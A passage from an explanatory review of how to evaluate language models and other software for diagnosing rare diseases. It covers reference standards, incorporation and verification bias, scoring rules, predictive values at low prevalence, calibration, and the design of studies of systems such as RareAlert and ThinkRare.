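Eiz AlDin and colleagues relied instead on a language model to read hospital notes. Four medical students checked its findings and agreed with each other fairly well, with a kappa of 0.71 (0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement). However, they checked only what the software had extracted, and it had extracted nothing from the notes of 777 of the 1,000 patients. If the software tended to miss diseases that language models know poorly, the benchmark contains too few of them and makes the tested models look better than they are.

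Follow-up can settle a case that no test could settle at the time, but it may also change what counts as the disease. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of appendicitis. Examining the removed appendix under a microscope reveals even slight inflammation, whereas follow-up shows only whether the patient recovered without surgery.

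Most studies of rare diseases will need more than one of these standards. Researchers should decide in advance which takes priority, record which one established each patient's diagnosis, and report recall separately for each standard. For example, a study might report recall of 70% for patients with a genetic finding and 45% for those diagnosed by a panel.

### When the model helps to settle the truth

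Incorporation bias arises when the index test's result is part of the evidence for the final diagnosis. Suppose a model lists the true disease for 50 of 100 patients. A panel then reads the model's lists along with the records, and for 10 of the other 50 patients it accepts one of the model's plausible but wrong suggestions as the diagnosis. The study will report a recall of 60% instead of 50%, and no one will be able to detect the error from its data.

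The remedy is blinded adjudication, in which the people who decide the diagnosis can't see the model's output. In the review by Bertens and colleagues, only 23 of the 53 studies that reported on blinding withheld the result of the test under study. However, *METRIC (MREnterography or ulTRasound in Crohn’s disease)*, the plan for a trial of two kinds of bowel scan, notes that a panel may get the diagnosis wrong if it can't see the scans. This is a concern for rare diseases, because the model may have suggested a disease that the panel overlooked.

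A staged design deals with most of this problem. The panel first records a diagnosis without seeing any model's output. It then sees the suggestions from every system in the study in one shuffled list, without the systems' names. If a suggestion seems plausible, the panel orders a test that could confirm or exclude it, and only the test result can change the recorded diagnosis. The bowel scan trial's planners considered a staged approach too laborious for a study of their size. It should be manageable for a few hundred patients, especially since the panel needs the second stage only when a system disagrees with its first diagnosis.

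Hiding the model's output from the panel doesn't make their diagnoses fully independent, because both may have read the same notes. *Sequential Application of Time-Stratified Demographic, Vital, Clinical–Laboratory, and Microbiology Variables*, a study of tests for sepsis, describes a similar difficulty. Its panel of three doctors could not see the results of two of the tests, but it did see temperatures and laboratory values that were also being assessed as tests. Similarly, a misleading sentence in a referral letter could lead a panel and a language model to the same wrong disease, and the model's answer would be scored as correct. The panel therefore needs evidence that the model didn't have, such as later test results.

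Incorporation bias can also arise before a study begins. If a laboratory used Exomiser to help diagnose its patients, a study of those diagnosed patients will favour Exomiser, because patients whose disease it missed are more likely to have remained undiagnosed. The same problem arises for language models when doctors consult a chatbot. Researchers who use recent records should ask which software contributed to each diagnosis.

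### Verification bias, worked with counts

Even a perfect reference standard gives misleading results if the model's output influences which patients receive it. Suppose that sequencing is always right and that researchers run a flagging model on 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have a rare genetic disease. The model flags 80 of these 100 and 90 of the other 900, so its true sensitivity is 80% and its true specificity is 90%. Sequencing is expensive, so the hospital sequences all the flagged patients but only a tenth of the unflagged ones.

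| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, all sequenced | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Unflagged, sequenced | 2 | 81 | 83 |
| Unflagged, not sequenced | 18 (unknown to the researchers) | 729 (unknown to the researchers) | 747 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

If the researchers leave out the 747 patients without a sequencing result, they will count 82 people with the disease, of whom the model flagged 80, for an apparent sensitivity of 98%. They will count 171 people without the disease, of whom the model left 81 unflagged, for an apparent specificity of 47%. This overstates the model's sensitivity, because it actually misses one in five people with the disease, and understates its specificity, because it rarely raises false alarms.

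The standard correction, which the statisticians Colin Begg and Robert Greenes devised, uses the sequenced patients to estimate the results of the others. Of the 83 unflagged patients with a sequencing result, 2 had the disease. If the same share of all 830 unflagged patients had it, the model missed 2/83 × 830 = 20 people. When the hospital sequences every flagged patient and a share f of the unflagged ones, the correction amounts to dividing the unflagged counts by f:

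corrected sensitivity = true positives / (true positives + false negatives / f) = 80 / (80 + 2/0.1) = 80%

corrected specificity = (true negatives / f) / (true negatives / f + false positives) = (81/0.1) / (81/0.1 + 90) = 90%

The correction assumes that, among patients with the same model result, the choice of whom to sequence does not depend on who has the disease. This is true if the hospital draws the 83 unflagged patients at random, but not if doctors pick the ones they are worried about. If the doctors' picks include 10 of the 20 patients whom the model missed, the formula estimates 100 missed patients instead of 20, and the corrected sensitivity falls to 80/180, or 44%. Nobody can tell from the data alone whether the assumption holds.

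Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, therefore repeat the advice to apply the reference standard to a random sample of people with negative results. In their own prostate cancer data, 221 men had negative results on all three screening tests, but only one of them had a biopsy. The simple correction would use that one man's result to represent the other 220.

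Even with a proper random sample, the corrected sensitivity is unreliable when there are few verified false negatives. In the example above, the 83 patients could by chance have included 1 or 3 of the missed patients instead of 2, which would have changed the corrected sensitivity to 89% or 73%. In about a quarter of such studies, the sample would include none or at least four, giving a sensitivity of 100% or at most 67%. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, found the same problem in published work. One study of a cervical cancer test reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, which a single false negative would have reduced to 70%.

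Researchers can make the estimate more precise by sampling more heavily among unflagged patients who are more likely to have the disease, such as those with several affected organs. This works as long as they choose patients at random within each group and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. *Operational performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria*, a study of rheumatic heart disease in children, verified all positive results and a stratified random sample of negative ones. It then used multiple imputation, which fills in each missing diagnosis many times using the child's test result, age, sex and other details. De Groot and colleagues recommend this method when factors other than the test result influence who gets verified, but it can use only recorded factors.

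If the hospital instead followed the 747 remaining patients for a year, the study could still overestimate sensitivity. Suppose follow-up uncovered 9 of the 18 who have the disease. The study would then count 91 people with the disease, and the apparent sensitivity would be 80/91, or 88%. This problem is called differential verification. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones inflates both sensitivity and specificity.

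de Groot and colleagues give a real case, a bedside test meant to rule out a broken elbow. Patients with a positive result had an X-ray, while most of the others had only a phone call after 7 to 10 days. But 181 patients with a negative result had an X-ray anyway. When the researchers used these patients to correct the results, the share of negative results that were right fell below the 97% that the test needed to be useful.

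Top-k recall is vulnerable in much the same way. Suppose 100 patients have a rare disease and the model lists the right disease for 50 of them. Doctors test for everything on the model's lists, so they confirm all 50, but they diagnose only 20 of the other 50 patients. Recall among diagnosed patients is then 50/70, or 71%, although the model was right for only half of the 100 patients. The best protection is to give every patient the same tests, whatever the model suggests.

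### Who decides whether an answer is right

Once the diagnoses are settled, a person or a program has to compare them with the model's answers. Of the 36 earlier publications that Reese and colleagues reviewed, 34 relied on people, usually doctors, for this comparison.

Scorers often disagree about near misses. Kanjee, Crowe and Rodman (2023), in *Accuracy of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model in a Complex Diagnostic Challenge*, collected 80 diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, excluded 10, and ran GPT-4 on the rest. Two of the researchers independently scored each list of suggestions. A 5 meant the list contained the exact diagnosis, a 4 meant it contained something very close, and a 0 meant it contained nothing close. The two gave the same score in 46 of 70 cases (66%), with a kappa of 0.57.

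The 66% probably understates how well people agree on the simpler question of whether a list contains the diagnosis, because the scorers had five grades to choose from. But it shows how unclear "close" is. One patient had a heart infection caused by *Listeria* bacteria, and GPT-4's list, which had Lyme carditis at the top, received a 4. Lyme carditis is also a bacterial infection of the heart, but ceftriaxone, a standard antibiotic for it, does not work against *Listeria*.

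To remove such judgements, Reese and colleagues scored answers with Mondo, an ontology that combines several disease catalogues and records which diseases are subtypes of which. Their software first searched for each answer among Mondo's disease names and synonyms. If it found no exact match, it took the most similar entry, as long as the similarity was above a set threshold. An answer counted as correct if it matched the true diagnosis or was a slightly broader category containing it. For example, "geleophysic dysplasia" was correct for a patient with geleophysic dysplasia 2. This is reasonable because neither the language models nor Exomiser had the DNA data needed to distinguish the subtypes.

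This method applies the same rule to thousands of answers, and anyone can repeat it. Its weak point is the matching step, which found no entry for about 5% of the language models' answers. Exomiser avoided this problem because it returns disease codes, but the effect is too small to explain its lead. If the unmatched answers were spread evenly over the ranks, they could have lowered o1-preview's top-1 recall by at most about 6 points, and o1-preview trailed Exomiser by 12 points.

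A third option is to have another language model grade the answers, as GPT-4o does for the RareArena cases. It gives 2 points for the exact disease or a synonym, 1 for a broader category, and 0 for anything else. Chen and colleagues report how well its scores agreed with those of two clinicians.

| Comparison | Kappa |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o and each clinician, first answer only | 0.95 and 0.97 |
| GPT-4o and each clinician, list of five | 0.83 and 0.87 |
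| The two clinicians with each other | 0.89 |

These results are good enough to make automatic grading a sensible choice for a set of 10,000 cases. They don't fully carry over to RaDaR's own evaluation, because Chen and colleagues changed the rule for broader categories and rewrote the grader's instructions.

A model grader can also favour some of the models it scores. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4o to find the position of the correct disease in each list, although it was also one of the models they were comparing. The risk is small if the grader sees only disease names, but using a grader from another company would remove it. RaDaR may also have an advantage, because its developers used the same kind of automatic scoring to select the answers it learned from. If the grader wrongly accepts certain answers, RaDaR may have learned to give them, while the other models had no chance to do so.

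Researchers can avoid matching disease names by asking the model for the causal gene, which has one standard symbol. But the gene *LMNA*, for example, is linked to 11 diseases in OMIM, so a correct gene doesn't guarantee a correct diagnosis. The approach also excludes every rare disease without a known causal gene.

### One disease, five answers

The scoring rule matters most for answers that are partly right. Long-chain 3-hydroxyacyl-CoA dehydrogenase (LCHAD) deficiency is an inherited disorder in which the body can't break down certain fats. The table shows how five answers would score under two rules that Chen and colleagues used, one for RareArena and a stricter one for hospital records.

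| Model's answer | Relation to the true diagnosis | RareArena score | Hospital records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long chain 3-hydroxyacyl-CoA dehydrogenase deficiency | Exact match | 2 | Correct |
| LCHAD deficiency | Synonym | 2 | Correct |
| 3-hydroxyacyl-CoA dehydrogenase deficiency | Narrow parent category | 1 | Wrong |
| Metabolic disease with cataract | Broad parent category | 0 | Wrong |
| Short chain 3-hydroxyacyl-CoA dehydrogenase deficiency | Wrong subtype | 0 | Wrong |

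The third and fourth answers are both categories that include the true disease, but only the third would help a doctor much. Chen and colleagues separate the two by accepting a parent category only if Orphanet lists fewer than 10 disorders under it. Without such a limit, a model could earn credit by answering "metabolic disease" for every patient with a metabolic disease.

The limit is a sensible precaution, but its effect depends on how finely a catalogue divides diseases. If a catalogue has a separate entry for each of the 22 or more genes behind Bardet-Biedl syndrome, the answer "Bardet-Biedl syndrome" would be too broad, even though most doctors would call it correct.

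Evaluators need to decide for each disease whether to count a wrong subtype as correct. Confusing the long-chain and short-chain deficiencies is serious, because the first is treated with a diet low in long-chain fats and the second usually with a drug that suppresses insulin. Confusing two genetic forms of Bardet-Biedl syndrome affects the patient's care much less. Reese and colleagues say they regard all forms of Bardet-Biedl syndrome as equivalent, but their detailed scoring rule accepts only the same disease or a broader one, which would make a wrong subtype incorrect. Which rule they used could affect Exomiser's score, because Exomiser tends to name precise subtypes.

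An answer can also be more specific than the recorded diagnosis. Such an answer scores 0 under the RareArena rule, but Chen and colleagues counted "more specific and accurate" answers as correct in their trial with doctors, along with "closely related" ones. Each rule may suit its purpose, but RaDaR's results from case reports, hospital records and the trial can't be compared directly.

Near misses are common enough for these scoring choices to change a model's reported accuracy. Zhao and colleagues had specialists review 200 cases in which DeepRare's first five suggestions did not include the right disease. In 77 of them (38.5%), DeepRare had found the right clinical category but the wrong disease within it, for example by confusing CTCF-related disorder with Cornelia de Lange syndrome, which looks similar. A rule that gave credit for the category would count all 77 as correct.

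### A scoring procedure

Researchers should write the scoring rules before they run any model, because scorers may be tempted to be generous once they know which model gave an answer. The rules should specify the version of the disease catalogue, the accepted synonyms and parent categories for each disease in the study, and which subtypes count as different diseases. They should also cover how to score answers that are more specific than the reference diagnosis or that name two diseases.

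Before grading, a program should cut every list of diagnoses to the same length, put the disease names into one format and remove the reasoning, since a system's writing style can reveal its identity. The graders then receive the lists in random order without knowing which system produced them.

If software does the grading, two clinicians should independently check random samples of the lists it accepted and the lists it rejected, with a third to settle disagreements. These checks can also be used to correct the measured recall. Suppose the software accepts 440 of 1,000 lists, for a recall of 44%. The clinicians check 100 accepted and 100 rejected lists, and overturn 14 of the acceptances and 4 of the rejections. The corrected number of successes is 440 × 0.86 + 560 × 0.04, or about 401, which lowers recall to about 40%. Like the correction for verification bias, this one works because the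 clinicians' sample was random.

Finally, the study should report results under both a strict and a lenient rule. The choice of rule can change which of two systems ranks higher, as in this invented example with 100 patients.

| Best answer in the first five | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact name or synonym | 40 | 45 |
| Narrow parent category | 12 | 3 |
| Wrong subtype | 8 | 2 |
| Nothing close | 40 | 50 |
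| **Strict recall (exact name or synonym)** | **40%** | **45%** |
| **Lenient recall (narrow parent also accepted)** | **52%** | **48%** |

Model B is better at naming the disease, and Model A is better at pointing to the right group of diseases. A clinic that will sequence the whole exome anyway might reasonably prefer Model A, because the sequencing can identify the subtype. A clinic that orders a test for one specific disease at a time should go by the strict figure and choose Model B. The researchers should decide in advance which of the two rules is the main one, based on the intended use.

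## Working out what a positive answer means when the disease is rare

When software flags a patient, the doctor needs to know how likely that patient is to have the disease. This probability is the positive predictive value, and it depends heavily on how common the disease is among the people tested. The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged people who do not have the disease.

### Predictive values in counts

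Suppose a health service gives 100,000 people a test with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and 1 in 2,000 of them has the disease. Fifty people have the disease, and the test flags 45 of them. It also flags 5% of the 99,950 people without the disease, or about 5,000. Only 45 of the roughly 5,040 flagged people have the disease, so the positive predictive value is 0.9%. The table gives the results for the same test and number of people at three prevalences.

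| Share with the disease | True positives | False positives | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 2,500 | 94.7% | 90.5% |
| 5% | 4,500 | 4,750 | 48.6% | 99.4% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 45 | about 5,000 | 0.9% | 99.995% |

A study with equal numbers of patients and healthy people would produce the first row. Applying that row's 94.7% to the general population would overstate the chance of disease by a factor of about 100.

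The calculation is an application of Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence. With p for the prevalence, the formulas are:

positive predictive value = sensitivity × p / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

negative predictive value = specificity × (1 − p) / (specificity × (1 − p) + (1 − sensitivity) × p)

When a disease is rare, a high negative predictive value does not show that a program diagnoses it well. The value here is 99.995%, but 99.95% of these people were free of the disease before anyone tested them, so a program that never flagged anybody would reach 99.95%.

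People often get these probabilities badly wrong. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), a paper about how people rely on AI advice, gives the example of breast cancer screening. If mammograms have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and 1% of the women screened have cancer, only about 7% of women with one positive mammogram have cancer. The paper cites research in which patients mistook sensitivity for predictive value, and notes that even expert clinicians find such judgements hard.

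### Likelihood ratios

The same calculation is quicker with odds. A probability of 5% corresponds to odds of 1 to 19. The positive likelihood ratio is the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate, here 90% / 5% = 18, which means that people with the disease are 18 times as likely to be flagged as people without it. The negative likelihood ratio is the share of patients missed divided by the specificity, here 10% / 95%, or about 0.11. Then

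odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

At a prevalence of 1 in 2,000, the odds before the test are 1 to 1,999. A positive result multiplies them by 18, giving odds of 18 to 1,999, which is again a probability of 0.9%.

This form makes it easy to work out how good a test must be to reach a given predictive value. A predictive value of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. If the odds start at 1 to 1,999, the likelihood ratio must be 1,999 / 9, or about 222. With a sensitivity of 90%, the false-positive rate can then be at most 0.9 / 222, or 0.4%, so the specificity must be about 99.6%. Raising the sensitivity from 90% to 100% while the specificity stayed at 95% would increase the predictive value only from 0.9% to 1.0%.

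A positive result from a very sensitive test can be very weak evidence of disease. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* discusses a test with a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 16%. Its positive likelihood ratio is 0.98 / 0.84, or about 1.2, so a positive result barely changes the odds of disease.

Likelihood ratios from two tests can be multiplied if the tests make their errors independently. Two independent positive results on a test with a ratio of 18 would raise a probability of 1 in 2,000 to about 14%. Running the same language model twice on the same notes does not have this effect, because whatever misled it the first time will probably mislead it again.

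### One named disease or any rare disease

A positive answer is much more reliable when the question is whether a patient has any rare disease than when it is whether the patient has a specific one, such as Pompe disease. Nguengang Wakap and colleagues estimate that 3.5 to 5.9% of people have a rare disease, but most individual rare diseases affect fewer than one person in a million. If 5% of the people tested have the condition, the example test is right about nearly half the people it flags. If one in a million has it, the test would produce about 56,000 false alarms for each patient found, and reaching a predictive value of 10% would take a likelihood ratio of about 111,000. Few combinations of symptoms provide evidence that strong, which is one reason doctors confirm a suspicion with a genetic or biochemical test.

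*Evaluating algorithmic approaches to rare disease case-finding* reports a median positive likelihood ratio of 1,167 for MendelScan, a very specific program that searches coded health records for 34 named diseases. The researchers tested it on 39,655 people with one of the diseases and two million random controls. Because the diseases were far more common in this group than in the general population, they recalculated the predictive values using each disease's real prevalence and found a median of 3.1%. They point out that England's health service fast-tracks patients with possible cancer on the basis of features with a predictive value of 3% or more, so a value this low can justify a review.

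The accuracy of such recalculations depends on the accuracy of the prevalence figures used. For Williams syndrome, a genetic disorder that affects the heart, development and facial features, the predictive value was 42% when calculated from a published prevalence and 11% when calculated from the share of patients whose records contained the diagnosis. The 11% is probably too low, because some patients have the syndrome without a recorded diagnosis. But published prevalences of rare diseases are often uncertain too, so it is best to report both predictive values.

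False alarms also add up across diseases. If a program raised 34 false alarms per million people, the rate of MendelScan's median algorithm, for each of Orphanet's 6,527 diseases, it would produce an average of 0.22 false alarms per person. If the errors were spread at random, about one unaffected person in five would get at least one. A language model can suggest any of these diseases, so researchers have to measure false alarms across its whole output rather than disease by disease.

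When that output is a list, they also need a rule for what counts as a positive result. Suppose a model can either list four diseases or answer "no rare disease suspected". A clinic runs it on 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have a rare disease.

| | Rare disease | No rare disease |
|---|---|---|
| List includes the correct disease | 30 | 0 |
| List contains only wrong diseases | 10 | 95 |
| "No rare disease suspected" | 10 | 855 |
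| Total | 50 | 950 |

The model produced a list of suggested diseases for each of 135 cases. The patient had a rare disease in 40 cases (30%), and the list included the correct disease in 30 cases (22%). But the lists contained 540 suggestions in total, of which only 30 (6%) were correct.

The right measure depends on what the doctor does next. If the list leads to exome sequencing, which can detect many diseases at once, the 30% matters most, because the patient may get the right diagnosis even if every suggestion on the list is wrong. If the doctor orders a separate test for each suggestion, the 17 wrong suggestions per correct one are a better guide to the cost.

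### What a benchmark of rare-disease patients leaves out

A benchmark that includes only patients with a rare disease, such as the one by Eiz AlDin and colleagues, cannot provide any of these figures.

Jiang and colleagues show that the omission can also lead researchers to choose the wrong measure of confidence. They compared two measures of confidence in a ranking program's first answer, its score and its lead over the second answer. For Exomiser, the score alone did not help, but the first answer was correct in 29.0% of the 10% of ultra-rare cases with the widest lead, compared with 13.3% of all ultra-rare cases.

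Their rare-disease benchmark always contained a correct answer, so they used other tasks to study what happens when there is none. In one, a search for scientific abstracts relevant to a claim, they removed some of the relevant abstracts. The first answer's lead over the second was now the worst of three signals for detecting whether a correct answer existed, because the first answer can fit much better than the second and still fit badly. A hospital that relied on this lead could therefore do well with rare-disease patients and still send many other people for needless tests.

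A benchmark's prompt can also reveal part of the answer. Suppose a model would assign a patient an 80% chance of a common disease, 12% of rare disease A and 8% of rare disease B. If the prompt states that the patient has a rare disease, that rules out the common one, and the chances become 60% for A and 40% for B. The model now ranks A first, with no new information about the patient's symptoms. If A is correct, the model's top diagnosis is scored as correct, even though it would have ranked A second in a clinic where nobody knew that the disease was rare.

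*Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (Rodman, Buckley and colleagues, 2023) includes a case whose wording probably misled GPT-4. The question presented the patient as having a urinary tract infection, but the patient had only bacteria in the urine and no symptoms. The true probability of an infection was at most 1%, but GPT-4's median estimate was 26%. The clinicians' median was 20%, so many of them seem to have accepted the label too. The study had no neutrally worded version of the case, so it can't show how much of the error came from the wording. Researchers can measure this effect by running every case with and without the sentence "this patient has a rare disease", including cases where the sentence is false.

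### Correcting a probability for a new prevalence

Some models give a probability with each answer. If that probability is accurate in one group of patients, it can be converted for another:

new odds = stated odds × (odds of disease in the new group / odds of disease in the old group)

Suppose a model gives a patient a 90% probability of having a disease, and its probabilities are accurate in a sample where half the patients have the disease. In that sample, the model's answer raises the odds of disease from 1:1 to 9:1, a factor of 9. In a clinic where 1% of patients have the disease, the odds start at 1:99. Multiplying them by 9 gives 1:11, a probability of about 8%.

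The correction assumes that the two places differ only in how common the disease is. Patients with the disease must have the same range of symptoms in both places, and so must people without it. The correction also requires a known starting prevalence. An uncalibrated language model doesn't have one, so researchers first have to compare its stated probabilities with the actual diagnoses in a sample with a known proportion of cases.

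In practice, sensitivity and specificity often change between settings because the patients differ, as with other spectrum effects. Usher-Smith and colleagues modelled a test for a disease that varies by degree. As the disease became less common, specificity rose and sensitivity fell, each by up to 30 percentage points, and the likelihood ratios changed by as much as tenfold. They expect similar changes when family doctors screen patients with a test that was developed on people already suspected of having the disease. Studies of real medical tests also tend to report lower specificity where the disease is more common.

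These changes come from the mix of patients, not from prevalence itself. A hospital with many rare-disease patients also sees many people with complicated common diseases. They are easier to mistake for rare-disease patients than a family doctor's other patients, who mostly have sore throats and bad backs. The safest approach is to start with a study from a similar setting and use the formula only for the remaining difference in prevalence.

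Comparing a tool's published specificity with the share of people it flags can show whether that specificity applies to the whole population. *An algorithm to identify patients aged 0–3 with rare genetic disorders* describes PheIndex, which flagged 1,088 of 93,154 newborns (1.2%) as possibly having an increased risk of a genetic disorder. Researchers who reviewed medical charts estimated its specificity at 97%. If that figure applied to all the newborns, PheIndex would have flagged at least 3% of them, or about 2,800. Its specificity among all newborns must have been at least 98.8%, so the 97% can describe only the children whose charts the researchers reviewed.

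### RareAlert's false alarms

A few systems have been tested on patients without a rare disease. *RareLens* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such test of a language model and describes software for several stages of rare disease care. The software's first component, RareAlert, estimates a patient's risk of having any rare disease from what a doctor knows at a first visit, namely the patient's age, sex, medical history and physical examination.

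To build it, the researchers had ten language models score each patient from 0 to 100. They trained a conventional machine-learning program to combine the ten scores, and then a single language model to reproduce the combined score. They used 157,525 cases, of which 42,836 (27%) involved a rare disease, and set aside a fifth of the total for testing.

On the test cases, RareAlert had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.917, meaning that a randomly chosen patient with a rare disease had a 91.7% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen patient without one. GPT-5 had an AUC of 0.905 without any special training. At the chosen threshold, RareAlert had a sensitivity of 77.8%, a specificity of 93.5% and a positive predictive value of 81.8%.

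The 81.8% applies only where 27% of patients have a rare disease. The researchers want to use RareAlert on every patient at a first visit, where the share would be much lower. It would probably be below even the 3.5 to 5.9% of the general population who have a rare disease, because many of those people already have a diagnosis.

RareAlert's specificity was also lower in a second test, on 371 patients with a rare disease and 916 without. Sensitivity was almost the same, at 78.4%. The paper gives overall accuracy as a range of 76.4 to 82.9% across RareAlert, doctors alone and doctors using RareAlert. If RareAlert was at the top of that range, it classified 1,067 of the 1,287 patients correctly. These included 291 patients with a rare disease, so it was right about 776 of the 916 without one, a specificity of 85%. At the bottom of the range, its specificity would be 76%. The table applies the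 results of both tests to different prevalences, using the more favourable 85% for the second.

| Share of patients with a rare disease | Predictive value, first test | Predictive value, second test (at best) |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | 82% | 66% |
| 5% | 39% | 21% |
| 1% | 11% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.5% |

Specificity was lower in the second test, where the false-alarm rate was at least 15%, up from 6.5% in the first. Prevalence can't explain the difference, because the two tests had almost the same share of rare-disease patients (27% and 29%). The patients without a rare disease were probably harder to classify in the second test.

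The source of the cases may have made the first test easier. The researchers searched for published case reports of each rare disease and added records from a Boston hospital. If most of the rare cases came from reports and most of the others from the hospital, RareAlert could have learned to recognise a case report. GPT-5 did nearly as well without training on these cases, which suggests that such learning added little. But case reports also tend to describe striking patients in careful detail, which would help any model. Measuring specificity only on published reports of common diseases would remove much of this advantage.

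The threshold is also a poor fit for screening. The researchers chose it to maximise the sum of sensitivity and specificity, which ignores prevalence. When at least 19 in 20 patients have no rare disease, one percentage point of specificity affects at least 19 times as many people as one point of sensitivity. A clinic could set a higher threshold, as the researchers suggest, but RareAlert would then miss more patients who have a rare disease.

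### ThinkRare's results in use

The Children's Hospital of Eastern Ontario (CHEO) has run the ThinkRare algorithm on its own patients. ThinkRare uses set rules to search routinely recorded information, according to 20Sense's *Finding the Needle in the Haystack*. Spichak (2026), in *How AI Is Speeding Up the Diagnostic Odyssey for Rare Diseases*, reports that it does not predict which disease a child has, and that the next version will use language models to read doctors' notes. The CHEO Research Institute states that ThinkRare scans records continuously and alerts the care team when it finds a possible case. The team then reviews the record and may refer the child for genetic testing.

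In a pilot project, ThinkRare searched nearly 260,000 records and found 15 children (about 6 per 100,000) who probably had an undiagnosed genetic disorder, according to Weekly Voice's *Canadian researchers develop AI algorithm to detect rare genetic disorders in children*. If just 1 in 1,000 of these children had an undiagnosed rare disease, there were about 260 to find, and ThinkRare found at most 6% of them. Like MendelScan, it seems to miss most patients in exchange for few false alarms.

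Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) reports that the hospital has since referred 41 flagged children for genetic testing, and that 70% of those with results had a rare disease. Spichak also reports 70%, from 21 diagnoses, which implies that about 30 children had results. If both reports describe the same children, about 11 were still waiting for results, and the final share with a rare disease will be between 51% (21 of 41) and about 78% (32 of 41). Even 51% would be a very good diagnosis rate for genetic testing.

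The care team decides which flagged children to refer, so the 70% is still not the predictive value of an alert. If the team had dismissed another 40 alerts after reading the records, ThinkRare would have been right about 21 of 70 children, or 30%. Dismissing an alert takes much less work than a genetic test, but a hospital planning to adopt the algorithm needs both percentages to estimate the workload.

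### Whether models estimate probabilities well

A model's probabilities are well calibrated if, among the patients to whom it gives a 10% chance of a disease, about 10% have it. Rodman and colleagues tested GPT-4's probability estimates in 2023. They gave it five short cases that 553 doctors and other clinicians had already answered, ran each case 100 times, and compared the estimates with reference values from research. The table shows the median estimates of the probability of disease after a positive test.

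| Case | Correct probability | GPT-4 | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 46–65% | 95% | 95% |
| Breast cancer | 3–9% | 8% | 50% |
| Reduced blood flow to the heart | 2–11% | 69% | 70% |
| Urinary tract infection | 0–8% | 90% | 80% |
| Statistics question | 2% | 2% | 95% |

GPT-4 solved the statistics question, which most clinicians got badly wrong, but did much worse on three of the four patients. In the heart case, it estimated a 3% chance of the condition before the test, within the correct range of 1 to 4%, but raised this to 69% after a positive result. That increase requires a likelihood ratio of about 72, whereas the reference values imply 2 or 3. So GPT-4 had a reasonable idea of how common the condition was but greatly overestimated what a positive test meant. GPT-4 is now an old model and none of the five cases involved a rare disease, so this is only weak evidence about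 how current models would do on rare diseases.

Jiang and colleagues tested this more directly by asking models to state their confidence in each diagnosis they suggested. The small models they tested were badly overconfident about diseases that affect fewer than 1 person in 100,000, but some still tended to give their better answers higher confidence. For one model, Qwen-32B, a correct first answer had a 90% chance of receiving higher confidence than a wrong one. These scores are useful for ranking cases, and researchers can convert them to realistic probabilities by checking how often the model was right at each confidence level.

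Risk scores need the same conversion. *RareAlert* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper on the same system, reports the scores that the ten original language models gave. A score of 100 was supposed to mean that the patient certainly had a rare disease. But 26% of the scores for patients with a rare disease were between 75 and 80, and so were 26% of the scores for patients without one. The likelihood ratio of such a score is therefore 1. About 24% of the patients in that dataset had a rare disease, and a patient with a score of 75 to 80 still had roughly a 24% chance of having one.

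RareAlert's training was meant to turn these scores into real probabilities, but at best they are accurate only for a mix of patients like its own. If a score of 80 correctly indicates an 80% probability where 27% of patients have a rare disease, the same score corresponds to a probability of about 36% where 5% have one, and about 10% where 1% do.

A separate program can calculate the probabilities instead. In the system described in *MoBayes* (2026), a language model talks with the patient, and another program applies Bayes' theorem to a table of how often each symptom occurs with each disease. The researchers tested it on 49 diseases, divided into three groups by prevalence, and it performed nearly the same on all three. GPT-5.4 alone was much less accurate on the least common diseases, even though it also declined to answer more often on them. The researchers attribute its lower accuracy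 to training text that mentions common diseases more often.

The "rare" group was the least common third of the 49 diseases, so the result may not hold for diseases that affect one person in a million. Favouring common diseases is also partly correct in a family doctor's surgery, where most patients have them. The separate design is attractive mainly because a clinic could enter its own prevalences, which is hard to do reliably with a language model alone.

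### Designing the study

A study that measures predictive values needs patients without a rare disease from the same clinic as the patients who have one, and the model must not be told which are which. Consecutive enrolment provides them automatically, but it may include few patients with common conditions that resemble a particular rare disease. For Marfan syndrome, these patients would include tall, thin teenagers with flexible joints and ordinary short sight, and for Bardet-Biedl syndrome, children with obesity from other causes. Researchers can recruit extra patients of this kind to find out which ones the model misdiagnoses, as long as they weight the results afterwards.

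Suppose half the unaffected patients in a study closely resemble rare-disease patients, compared with a tenth of those in the clinic. The model's specificity is 85% for the lookalikes and 99% for the others. Its overall specificity is therefore 92% in the study, but would be 0.1 × 85% + 0.9 × 99%, or 97.6%, in the clinic. With a sensitivity of 80% and a prevalence of 1%, the study's specificity gives a positive predictive value of 9%, and the clinic's gives 25%.

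The prompt should be identical for every patient, allow the answer "no rare disease suspected", and ask for a probability so that researchers can examine different thresholds without rerunning the model. An answer that names only common diseases should count as negative. Researchers should fix these rules in advance, because they could otherwise count a vague answer such as "consider referral if symptoms persist" as either positive or negative.

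Some of the supposedly unaffected patients will have an undiagnosed rare disease, so correctly flagging them will look like a false alarm. The MendelScan researchers acknowledge this problem. Specialists should therefore review flagged controls, along with a random sample of unflagged ones to avoid verification bias. Small errors in the labels matter more as specificity rises. In *RareLens*, software and human reviewers disagreed about whether a disease was rare in 0.8% of 1,000 checked cases. Disagreement at that rate hardly affects a specificity of 93.5%, but it would prevent evaluators from telling whether a model had reached 99.6%.

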